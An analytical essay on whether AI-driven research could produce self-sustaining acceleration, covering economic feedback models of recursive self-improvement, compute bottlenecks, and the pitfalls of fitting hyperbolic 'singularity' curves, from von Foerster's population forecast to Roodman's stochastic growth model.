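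Someone, evidently Hanson, replies in a comment under the post that the two views differ by degree and that what matters is how well grounded the concepts are. Hanson had earlier argued that inventing new mechanisms is far too easy, and that forecasters should first show that a concept works on familiar cases with good data. By that standard, "intelligence" and "self-improvement" had little support in 2008. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave plenty of room for error.

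Yudkowsky's own example of a successful causal forecast shows how demanding the standard is. In 1942 Enrico Fermi tested the first nuclear reactor by having a neutron-absorbing rod withdrawn in steps. After each step, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Before one further step, Fermi predicted that the level would keep climbing, and it doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. The earlier readings alone would have suggested another plateau. Fermi could predict the change because he understood how neutrons multiply, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody understood the equivalent process in AI nearly as well.

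Hanson's caution is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of an explosion, but it doesn't support the one-in-a-billion probability. His reference class consists of changes in the growth process, and he expected another such change to make the economy grow far faster. The two men disagreed about what would drive the change and how much anyone could know about it in advance, but neither expected the recent trend to continue indefinitely.

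A claim that the mechanism is new deserves more weight if it specifies a measurable change and what should follow from it. Unlike the claim that the old rules no longer apply, the claim that AI will do the research can meet this test, because researchers can measure how much work AI systems do and how much faster the work goes.

The disagreement is mainly about the second premise, that automating research changes the process. Few people would dispute that a distribution fitted before a change assumes no change, or that people did most of the research behind the older scores. But a technology can help improve itself for decades while its trend stays straight, as happened with chip design. Past volatility would be badly misleading only if automated AI research created enough feedback to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress.

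## When AI-driven research speeds itself up

Economists' standard tool for weighing feedback against growing difficulty is an equation for how research produces new ideas, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Several groups have since adapted it to AI, most thoroughly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues. "Recursive self-improvement" means AI improving AI, but people use it for anything from a little help with coding to research without humans. The nine economists therefore ask more narrowly when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power (compute) stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

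### From Jones's equation to a feedback loop

In Jones's equation, the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already achieved:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^φ.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute. L is research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The exponents λ and φ are elasticities, so a 1% rise in L increases dA/dt by λ%, and a 1% rise in A increases it by φ%.

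Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers never changes, the growth rate will have halved by the time efficiency has quadrupled, because researchers found the easiest improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues note that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research.

AI then enters as a second kind of researcher. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the total research effort R (which replaces L in the equation), and more effort produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In total, a 1% rise in A makes progress faster by E%, where

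E = φ + λ × ρ × κ.

The elasticity κ is the percentage rise in capability from 1% more algorithmic efficiency, and ρ is the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more capability. With human researchers and compute fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(E−1), so there are three regimes:

- If E is below 1, growth slows down as A rises, and progress fades.
- If E is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at a constant rate.
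- If E is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. This is self-sustaining acceleration, and if E never fell, A would reach infinity at a finite date.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the regimes with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes twice as many, every doubling takes 2 months. If each takes one and a half times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings is over after eight months. Research gets harder in all three cases, but progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

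Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that it unquestionably would. Rapid progress also doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold of one from a model with a delay between an AI improvement and the better research it leads to. In the simplest version of the model, a bigger research budget speeds up progress without changing which side of the threshold the system is on. Progress in a system just above the threshold may at first look ordinary.

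The delay also limits how fast feedback can build up. Suppose each extra gain in capability produces another gain 1.5 times as large one development cycle later, and a cycle takes six months. The effect of the original gain then grows at most 2.25-fold a year, however much research a company does, unless it shortens the cycle.

Measurements from a single company could also miss some of the feedback, because companies learn from each other. Suppose there are two companies, and each unit of improvement at one leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Each company on its own is below the threshold of 1, but their combined feedback is 1.1.

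### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To compare the threshold with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition E > 1 as

[λ ÷ (1 − φ)] × ρ × κ > 1.

The first term is the return to research. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, growing effort exactly offsets growing difficulty, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The economists use an estimate that efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort, a combination of staff and compute, also triples, which gives a return of 1.

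They set κ to 6.5. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so κ is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency or training compute rises by a factor of about 2.7. Doubling either adds 4.5 points. This assumes that better algorithms and more compute have interchangeable effects on capability.

There is almost no direct evidence on ρ, so they solve for it from the condition 1 × ρ × 6.5 > 1. ρ must exceed about 0.15, which means one extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

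The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated in a survey that AI had raised their productivity about fourfold, which is about 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. At 15% per point, the rise would have been nearly twelvefold. The economists consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself.

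### How easily the verdict changes

The same paper lists other estimates of algorithmic progress, including one of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Cunningham and colleagues don't run their calculation with this figure. Using it would raise the return to research from 1 to ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or about 2.1, and, with everything else unchanged, lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then be above the threshold, which would reverse the result.

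However, the tenfold estimate fits badly with the other numbers. With κ at 6.5, a tenfold yearly rise in efficiency would add 15 ECI points a year. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add about 10 more. The total of 25 is far above the 14 points that Epoch AI measured. If compute has kept growing at that pace, κ would have to be about 3.7 to match the measured 14 points, and the threshold would return to 13%.

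| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | κ | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point | Rise needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.5 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 10-fold | 6.5 | 7% | 3-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.7, to match the ECI trend | 13% | 8-fold |

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold rise, which is enough only in the second row. That row could still be right, since estimates of training compute for models released after 2024 are poor and growth in training compute may have slowed.

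The 9% is also an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on the effect of the next ECI point. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine of the 16 points, those points raised research effort by about 15% each, right at the original threshold. The economists think the effect is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Two of them write in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

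In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similarly uncertain result with a different model. He objects that the standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could replace a leading researcher. His model separates growth in the share of research tasks AI can do from growth in the work it produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. A self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1 on each.

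Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on the input ranges he chose. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress had an acceleration, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

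The calibrations leave open whether AI research is safely below the threshold, because the answer depends on a number that sources estimate very differently. One analysis that Tadepalli cites finds that improvements that work at any scale of training produced only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. Another finds that the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls by a factor of 3.2 each year.

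### The case for an explosion

Forethought considers what would happen once AI systems can do all of the research. Doubling efficiency would then let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort. This makes ρ × κ equal to 1, so only the return to research matters. On this view, the return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use would put a fully automated company exactly on the threshold.

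Forethought thinks the return is probably higher. The estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for four other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures mostly measure how efficiently developers can train or run a given system. They leave out both improvements made after the main training and entirely new abilities, and Forethought suggests that counting each could raise the return by up to a factor of two. It settles on a range of roughly 1 to 4.

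The historical estimates come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. Forethought lowers its range to 0.5–2 for a world with fixed hardware. This is a significant change because the new range includes values well below the threshold.

Another obstacle is that a new model can take months to train. Forethought replies that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. Long training runs would delay an explosion without preventing it, provided developers can keep shortening them without giving up too much progress.

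### Experiments, data and human judgement

The strongest objection may be that AI researchers would run out of compute for experiments. An idea for a better algorithm is worth little until someone tests it, and tests on the largest models take a lot of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on whether researchers can substitute for compute. If careful thinking can replace many experiments, an explosion is possible even with fixed compute. If researchers and compute are strong complements, like drivers and lorries, extra AI researchers soon add almost nothing. An explosion would then require φ above 1, but in that case human researchers alone could already have produced one.

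Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can replace research labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, companies bought more of it per researcher. The size of this response gives the elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means that labour and compute are substitutes. Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggested that compute could easily replace labour.

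They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments that a company could run near the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. If the true ratio was constant, getting its value wrong would do little harm, but nobody knows whether it was. Using a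 fixed ratio also assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, even though the second version is meant for studying that number.

Training compute could be a bottleneck too. Many past algorithmic improvements worked much better on large models than on small ones. If this continues, automated researchers could discover algorithms that have little effect until someone builds larger computers. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because companies kept building larger models. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount.

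Data could also run short. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better training data, and developers may benefit only once from filtering out poor text. AI systems might weaken this limit by helping to create the practice problems used in later stages of training.

Nathan Lambert puts more weight on human judgement in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. He gives three reasons. First, AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers combine many ideas without making the model worse at something else. Second, thousands of similar agents tend to produce similar ideas. Third, people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

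He illustrates the second reason with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among n workers, the job becomes

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ n]

times faster. When people have to do 10% of the work, even an unlimited number of AI agents can make research only ten times faster. Lambert notes that a researcher might manage three or four agents well, but very few people could think of 300 tasks a day for them.

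Amdahl's law gives a fixed ceiling on the speedup only if the human share of the work stays fixed. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. A 10% share would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two, raising the ceiling from 10 times to 25 and then to about 60. Lambert and Tadepalli differ mainly over whether judgement is one more long task or a different kind of ability. Tadepalli assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Nobody has shown that this holds for choosing a research direction, which might take an expert five minutes.

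### Growth spurts and narrow progress

Bottlenecks can also end an acceleration after it has begun. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt" and expect uneven help from AI to cause some. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Progress on that process could accelerate for a while, but even if its cost fell to nothing, the total cost would only halve. The gain would be 4.5 ECI points, or less than four months of progress at 15 points a year.

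Experiments on NanoGPT, a small language model, show signs of this limit. METR researchers had AI agents look for ways to train it faster. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human labour declined much more slowly. The experiments cover only one small, heavily optimised task, and better agents may get further before they stall.

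An acceleration could also be narrow. The feedback loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, but AI could get better at that without getting better at running a business or caring for patients. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise that kind of task millions of times. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate without the wider economy accelerating similarly. A benchmark index such as the ECI might exaggerate the change if most of its tests have answers that are easy to check.

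Progress could accelerate even if the software loop alone is too weak to sustain acceleration, because more capable AI also brings in revenue and investment, which companies use to buy more compute. The 15% threshold leaves out this feedback because it holds compute fixed.

### A 45-point year below the threshold

Progress could be very fast for a year even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. Suppose automation permanently raises research effort tenfold. With a return to research of 1 and no feedback, algorithmic efficiency eventually becomes ten times higher than it would have been, a gain of 15 ECI points. With feedback at the strength implied by the 9% estimate, each round of gains produces a further round 0.56 times as large. The rounds add up to about 2.3 times the original gain, or 34 points. Much of this gain could arrive within a short time, before growth returns to its old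 rate.

Forethought estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and the return to research is only 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Five doublings would still take only about ten months and make the software roughly 30 times as efficient.

If these doublings count as doublings of algorithmic efficiency, five add about 22 ECI points and ten add 45, the size of the jump priced earlier. With a first doubling of one month and fixed hardware, the times are:

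| Return to research | Time for 5 doublings (22 points) | Time for 10 doublings (45 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (progress fades) | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 (steady exponential growth) | 5 months | 10 months |
| 3 (self-sustaining acceleration) | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Under these assumptions, any return above about 0.95 produces a 45-point year, so a company slightly below the threshold could still have one. With a return of 0.7, a 45-point year would require the first doubling to take about a week. The size of the initial speed-up therefore matters as much as the feedback that follows. Forethought bases its estimate partly on the millions of AI researchers that a company could run on the computers it used for training. But it concedes that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million of them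 would do the work of only a few thousand people.

Forecasters who consider the mechanism give much higher odds than the noise models do. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both odds assume that AI has already fully automated the research. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, was 8%. The ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so tripling that growth rate would mean a rise of about 45 points a year. These figures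 are all judgements, and the survey covers several years, but even 8% is far above the odds of one in a few hundred that heavy-tailed noise models give for a single year.

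## Fitting curves that reach infinity at a finite date

If E stays above 1, algorithmic efficiency grows hyperbolically, meaning its growth rate rises with its level and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody knows E well enough to calculate that date, so some forecasters fit a hyperbolic curve to past data and read the date off the curve.

### Why the curve has an end date

Let x be any growing quantity, and suppose that its growth rate is proportional to x^p. Then

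dx/dt = c × x^(1+p).

If p is 0, the growth rate is constant and x grows exponentially. If p is positive, solving the equation gives

x(t) = x(0) ÷ (1 − p × g × t)^(1/p),

where g is the growth rate at the start. The expression in brackets falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1 ÷ (p × g), when x becomes infinite.

Each time x doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^p, so each doubling takes less time than the last, as in Yudkowsky's example of researchers running on ever-faster computers. If p is 1 and x initially grows at 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years and x reaches infinity after 50.

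For algorithmic efficiency, p is E − 1. If efficiency is now tripling every year, and human researchers and compute stay fixed from now on, efficiency reaches infinity in about 22 months with E at 1.5, 9 years with E at 1.1 and 91 years with E at 1.01. A small error in E can therefore move the date by decades.

### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known fit of this kind is *Doomsday* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), which appeared in the journal *Science*. Animals in a crowded environment compete for food, so population models usually assume that growth slows as numbers rise. The three engineers argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural limits. They let the growth rate rise with population N, which leads to

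N = K ÷ (t₀ − t)^k,

where t₀ is the date of infinity and k is 1/p.

They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was 0.99, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. The best-fitting curve reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal part corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, but the exact day was a joke because the margin of error was so wide.

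The fit itself was impressive. The estimates typically differed from the curve by only about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Napoleon, using the population figures available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. For three decades after publication, the population was slightly ahead of the curve:

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
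|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population only began to fall behind it around 1993.

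By then the growth rate had long been falling. Our World in Data (2025) puts its peak at 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the paper appeared. Other estimates put the peak a few years later, at 2.1%. The formula required growth of about 1.6% in 1963, so the population was then growing faster than predicted. By 2020 the formula required about 15%, but Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* reports that actual growth had fallen below 1%.

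The size of the population therefore roughly matched the forecast for about thirty years after growth had stopped accelerating. Someone checking the growth rate instead could have seen much earlier that the forecast was failing.

The date has passed. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

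### What stopped the acceleration

In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains the failure. Population growth had accelerated mainly because fewer children were dying. Once child mortality was low, it could not fall much further, and there is a biological limit to how many children a woman can have. People also began to want smaller families, and in surveys, people almost everywhere now say they want about two children.

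Ediev nevertheless thinks the formula may have captured a real feedback loop. More people produced more knowledge, which helped more people survive. The loop weakened when better technology stopped producing faster population growth, which corresponds to a fall in one of the elasticities used to describe AI research.

A later fit shows how much the date of infinity depends on the period a forecaster chooses. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) used population data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found that a steep hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 fits only the data from about 1700 to 2000. The data before 1700 follow a slower curve that reaches infinity in 3130. If that curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. He attributes the shift to the steeper curve to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

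A forecaster in 1700 with perfect data and the right type of curve would therefore have missed the date implied by later growth by 1,100 years, because the curve's parameters were about to change. Yakovenko also replaces the infinite value with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. That forecast already looks too low, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

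The end of the acceleration is only partly reassuring, because the population grew about tenfold between 1700 and 2000 without coming close to infinity. A 45-point year likewise doesn't require AI progress to keep accelerating.

### A singularity as a sign of change

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted related curves to world population, world output and stock market indices, and found that they reach infinity at a common date of about 2052, give or take ten years. They took the date as a sign that the existing pattern of growth would have to end, rather than that anything would become infinite. Similarly, physicists often find that a formula diverges near a point where a material changes state.

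This is more sensible than predicting infinity, since a hyperbolic trend can't continue past its singular date. But it doesn't help much with timing. By their figures, population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the predicted date. They argue that friction and limited resources smooth out a real singularity, and that 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, but it is still a long time for someone planning for the change.

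The interpretation is also hard to test, because faster growth can be taken as a sign that the singularity is approaching and slower growth as a sign that the transition has begun. The date also doesn't indicate what comes next. World population growth slowed, but Johansen and Sornette also considered a transition to a "qualitatively new level". A forecaster pricing a jump needs to know both when the process will change and in which direction.

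### Why the date is so uncertain

A larger exponent can offset a later singular date. On a hyperbolic curve, the current growth rate is the exponent, k, divided by the number of years left until the singular date. Growth of 2% a year fits a k of 1 with 50 years left and a k of 2 with 100 years left equally well. To tell these apart, the forecaster has to measure how quickly the growth rate itself is changing, which is much harder.

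Johansen and Sornette ran into this problem when they fitted world population. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the singular date, and the best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three curves captured the recent acceleration. When they fitted the date and the exponent together, they got 2078 and 1.9. Adding regular oscillations to the formula moved the date to 2056. They estimated their ten-year margin by repeating this last fit with some of the data removed, and the fit to data ending in 1970 differed clearly from the others. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a date of around 2100 also fits reasonably well, with an exponent of 1.17.

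A short series makes matters worse because it may not even show which type of curve is right. The following curves all start at 1 and initially grow by 2% a year:

| Curve | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| Quadratic | 1.24 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 2 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 4 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1.25 | 2 | infinite |

After ten years, the highest and lowest curves are only about 2% apart. The typical scatter in von Foerster's data, 7%, would hide that difference. Two thousand years of population data were enough to rule out a single exponential, but AI records cover only a few years. A good hyperbolic fit therefore means little until someone has compared it with simpler curves, as Epoch AI has done for several AI measures.

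These fits also treat noise as scatter around a fixed curve. But if a lucky year speeds up later growth, it also moves the date when the curve reaches infinity. The economist David Roodman therefore built random shocks into the growth process itself.

### How the choice of scale can create a singularity

A forecaster can also add or remove curvature by changing the scale. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line but hyperbolic growth still curves upwards, which makes the two easier to tell apart. Johansen and Sornette, however, fitted a hyperbolic curve to the logarithm of world output, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. They therefore assumed much more extreme growth in output itself than a hyperbola fitted to the original figures would imply.

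METR's time horizon could reach infinity at a finite date without any acceleration in the underlying ability. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. Its 50% time horizon is then roughly 7 hours. If developers lower that chance by one percentage point every month, the time horizon doubles to about 14 hours after five months and doubles again to about 28 hours two and a half months later. After ten months, the chance is zero and the time horizon is infinite.

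The error rate fell by the same amount each month. If it had fallen by a fixed percentage instead, the time horizon would have grown exponentially. An upward bend in the time horizon can therefore come from METR's definition of it, so it isn't evidence of feedback unless research has also become faster.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, uses this property of time horizons in its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, a milestone the group calls an automated coder. The model extends METR's trend, but usually assumes each doubling of the time horizon needs a smaller increase in effective compute than the one before. If effective compute grows steadily, each doubling then takes less time than the last.

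The group argues that AI systems will eventually do better than people on tasks of every length. The AI systems' time horizon will then be infinite, so the trend must at some point rise faster than an exponential. The group treats the speed-up from AI doing research as a separate factor, which makes sense because the argument would apply even if people continued to do all the research.

The size of the reduction has an enormous effect. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, the total is

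T + T × r + T × r² + … = T ÷ (1 − r).

With a first doubling of 4 months, infinity arrives after 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months if each doubling is 10% shorter, and after 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 months if each is 5% shorter. The number of doublings completed along the way is:

| Length of each doubling | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 months | 3 | 6 | 9 | never |
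| 5% shorter each time | 3.2 | 7.0 | 11.7 | 80 months |
| 10% shorter each time | 3.4 | 8.7 | 21.9 | 40 months |

After one year, the time horizon in the bottom row is only about 30% longer than in the top row, but after three years it is more than 7,000 times as long. If we can't tell from the data whether there is a 5% reduction or none, we also can't tell whether the time horizon will reach infinity in under seven years or never reach it.

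The assumption also makes the forecast insensitive to the difficulty of the target. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a thousandfold increase in the time horizon takes about 26 months and a millionfold increase takes about 35. With constant doublings, they take 40 and 80 months. A forecaster who assumes shrinking doublings can therefore be badly wrong about what an automated coder requires and still get almost the same date. This stability comes from the shape of the curve rather than from evidence about AI, so it doesn't show that the forecast is robust.

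### What the AI Futures Project has changed

The *AI Futures Model* contains much of the published criticism of its own approach. It calls the argument for faster-than-exponential growth confusing and says that it depends on how one interprets time horizons. Users can choose an ordinary exponential instead. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, this moves the forecast date for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data moves the date four years earlier, to 2030.

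Kokotajlo thought the recent speed-up was unlikely to be the beginning of the predicted bend. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, even though nobody expects those to reach infinity. He thought a better explanation was that companies had begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and he thought this spending couldn't keep growing so quickly. He also worried that METR might soon be unable to afford tasks long enough to keep measuring the trend, in which case the data could run out before the curves had separated.

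The group also found problems in its earlier model, published in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*. With median settings, that model predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone, in January 2027 if doubling times shrank and in September 2028 if the trend was exponential. The new model's date is December 2031. About two years of the five-year delay come from reducing the effect of early AI assistance on research. The old model implicitly assumed that improvements to AI software never became harder to find, and it contained a programming error that exaggerated the help from early systems. Another year comes from including the compute needed for experiments.

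In the old model, after full automation, each doubling of research uplift (how much AI speeds up research) took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so the series reached infinity after 3.3 times the length of its first doubling. In the new model's median case, if AI gets better only at choosing and interpreting experiments, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so the series never reaches infinity. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations. These ratios describe research uplift rather than time horizons, and rising compute could still speed up progress. The central estimate changed from shortening doublings to lengthening ones mainly because the group modelled the process differently, not because it saw an acceleration fade in the data.

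Shrinking doubling times are a reasonable possibility for a measure with no upper limit, and a model that left them out would be overconfident. The *AI Futures Model* warns that many of its settings are guesses. But it is a mistake to treat a date from a model with shrinking doubling times as a result of the time horizon data, because much of it comes from an assumption about the curve.

### Five AI measures and a date in 2034

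A deliberately absurd example comes from Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. He fitted a hyperbola to five measures connected with AI:

- scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge;
- the amount of text a model can process for a dollar;
- the time between releases of leading models;
- the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot;
- the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour.

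For each measure, he looked for the date at which the hyperbola fitted best. Four measures had no such date, because the fit kept improving as he moved the date further into the future, which means that a straight line fitted better. Only the number of papers about emergence had a best date. He puts it in 2034 and gives it to the millisecond.

Of the measures Pedersen tested, only researchers' excitement was heading for infinity. When a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, he corrected them, and the predicted date didn't change. Copilot's share had only two data points, so a hyperbola could fit them perfectly. He also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before the test, which would turn exponential growth into a straight line.

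Still, his test is better than fitting a hyperbola and reporting the date, because it can reject a series with no sign of a singularity. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Von Foerster's population data also had a clear best-fitting date, covered two thousand years and had a plausible feedback mechanism behind it, but growth began to slow three years later.

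## A random growth model with feedback built in

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes his model of the world economy, and his technical paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) gives the mathematics. The model must explain both the near-stagnation of the Stone Age and the growth of the last century with the same few fixed parameters, so it is a good test of whether a model fitted to the past can estimate the probability of an acceleration caused by feedback.

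### The equation

Let Y be gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Over a very short time dt, it changes by

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

This is a stochastic differential equation, an equation for growth that includes a random shock at every instant. It has three terms:

- The first term, s × Y^(1+B), stands for output that people reinvest in whatever produces more output, including new ideas. Dividing it by Y gives s × Y^B, its contribution to the growth rate. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, so B measures the feedback.
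- The second, δ × Y, is a constant percentage gain or loss each year, whatever the size of the economy. A negative δ represents depreciation, such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills.
- The last term contains the noise. dW is a random shock with an average of zero, and the variance of the accumulated shocks grows in proportion to time. σ sets their size.

If B is zero, the growth rate no longer depends on Y, and the logarithm of output follows the ordinary random walk with drift. With B at 0.55, the estimate Roodman prefers, a lucky shock that makes the economy 10% larger also raises its growth rate by about 5%, for example from 3% to 3.16% a year. Small shocks can therefore have large effects over thousands of years. In one of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE.

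The noise term looks odd because he chose it partly for convenience. It lets him replace Y with X = Y^(−B), which shrinks towards zero as output grows towards infinity. X follows a random process that financial economists already use, and its probability distribution has an exact formula. The drawback is that B controls both the feedback and how the noise changes with the size of the economy. He warns that this could make the estimates of historical randomness wrong.

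### Twelve thousand years of output

The data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. For the first date, Roodman multiplies an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year, which gives $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. The 2019 figure is $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much. The early numbers are very rough. Between the few dates with direct estimates of income, he assumes income per person rose along with population.

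He estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the actual series most probable. For each date, the formula gives the probability of the observed output given the previous observation. The formula works for gaps of any length, which is useful because the first gap is 5,000 years and the last is nine. He gives older figures less weight, down to about a third of the weight of modern ones.

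His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. With the same parameters at both dates, the fitted equation gives expected growth of about 0.016% a year in 10,000 BCE, a rate at which output would take more than four thousand years to double, and about 7% a year in 2019.

This model qualifies the critics' argument, because it shows that a model with constant parameters can produce dramatic acceleration if one of them describes feedback. Farming and industry don't have to be new processes here, since the same equation can generate both slow and fast growth. The ordinary random walk rules out acceleration because its drift is constant.
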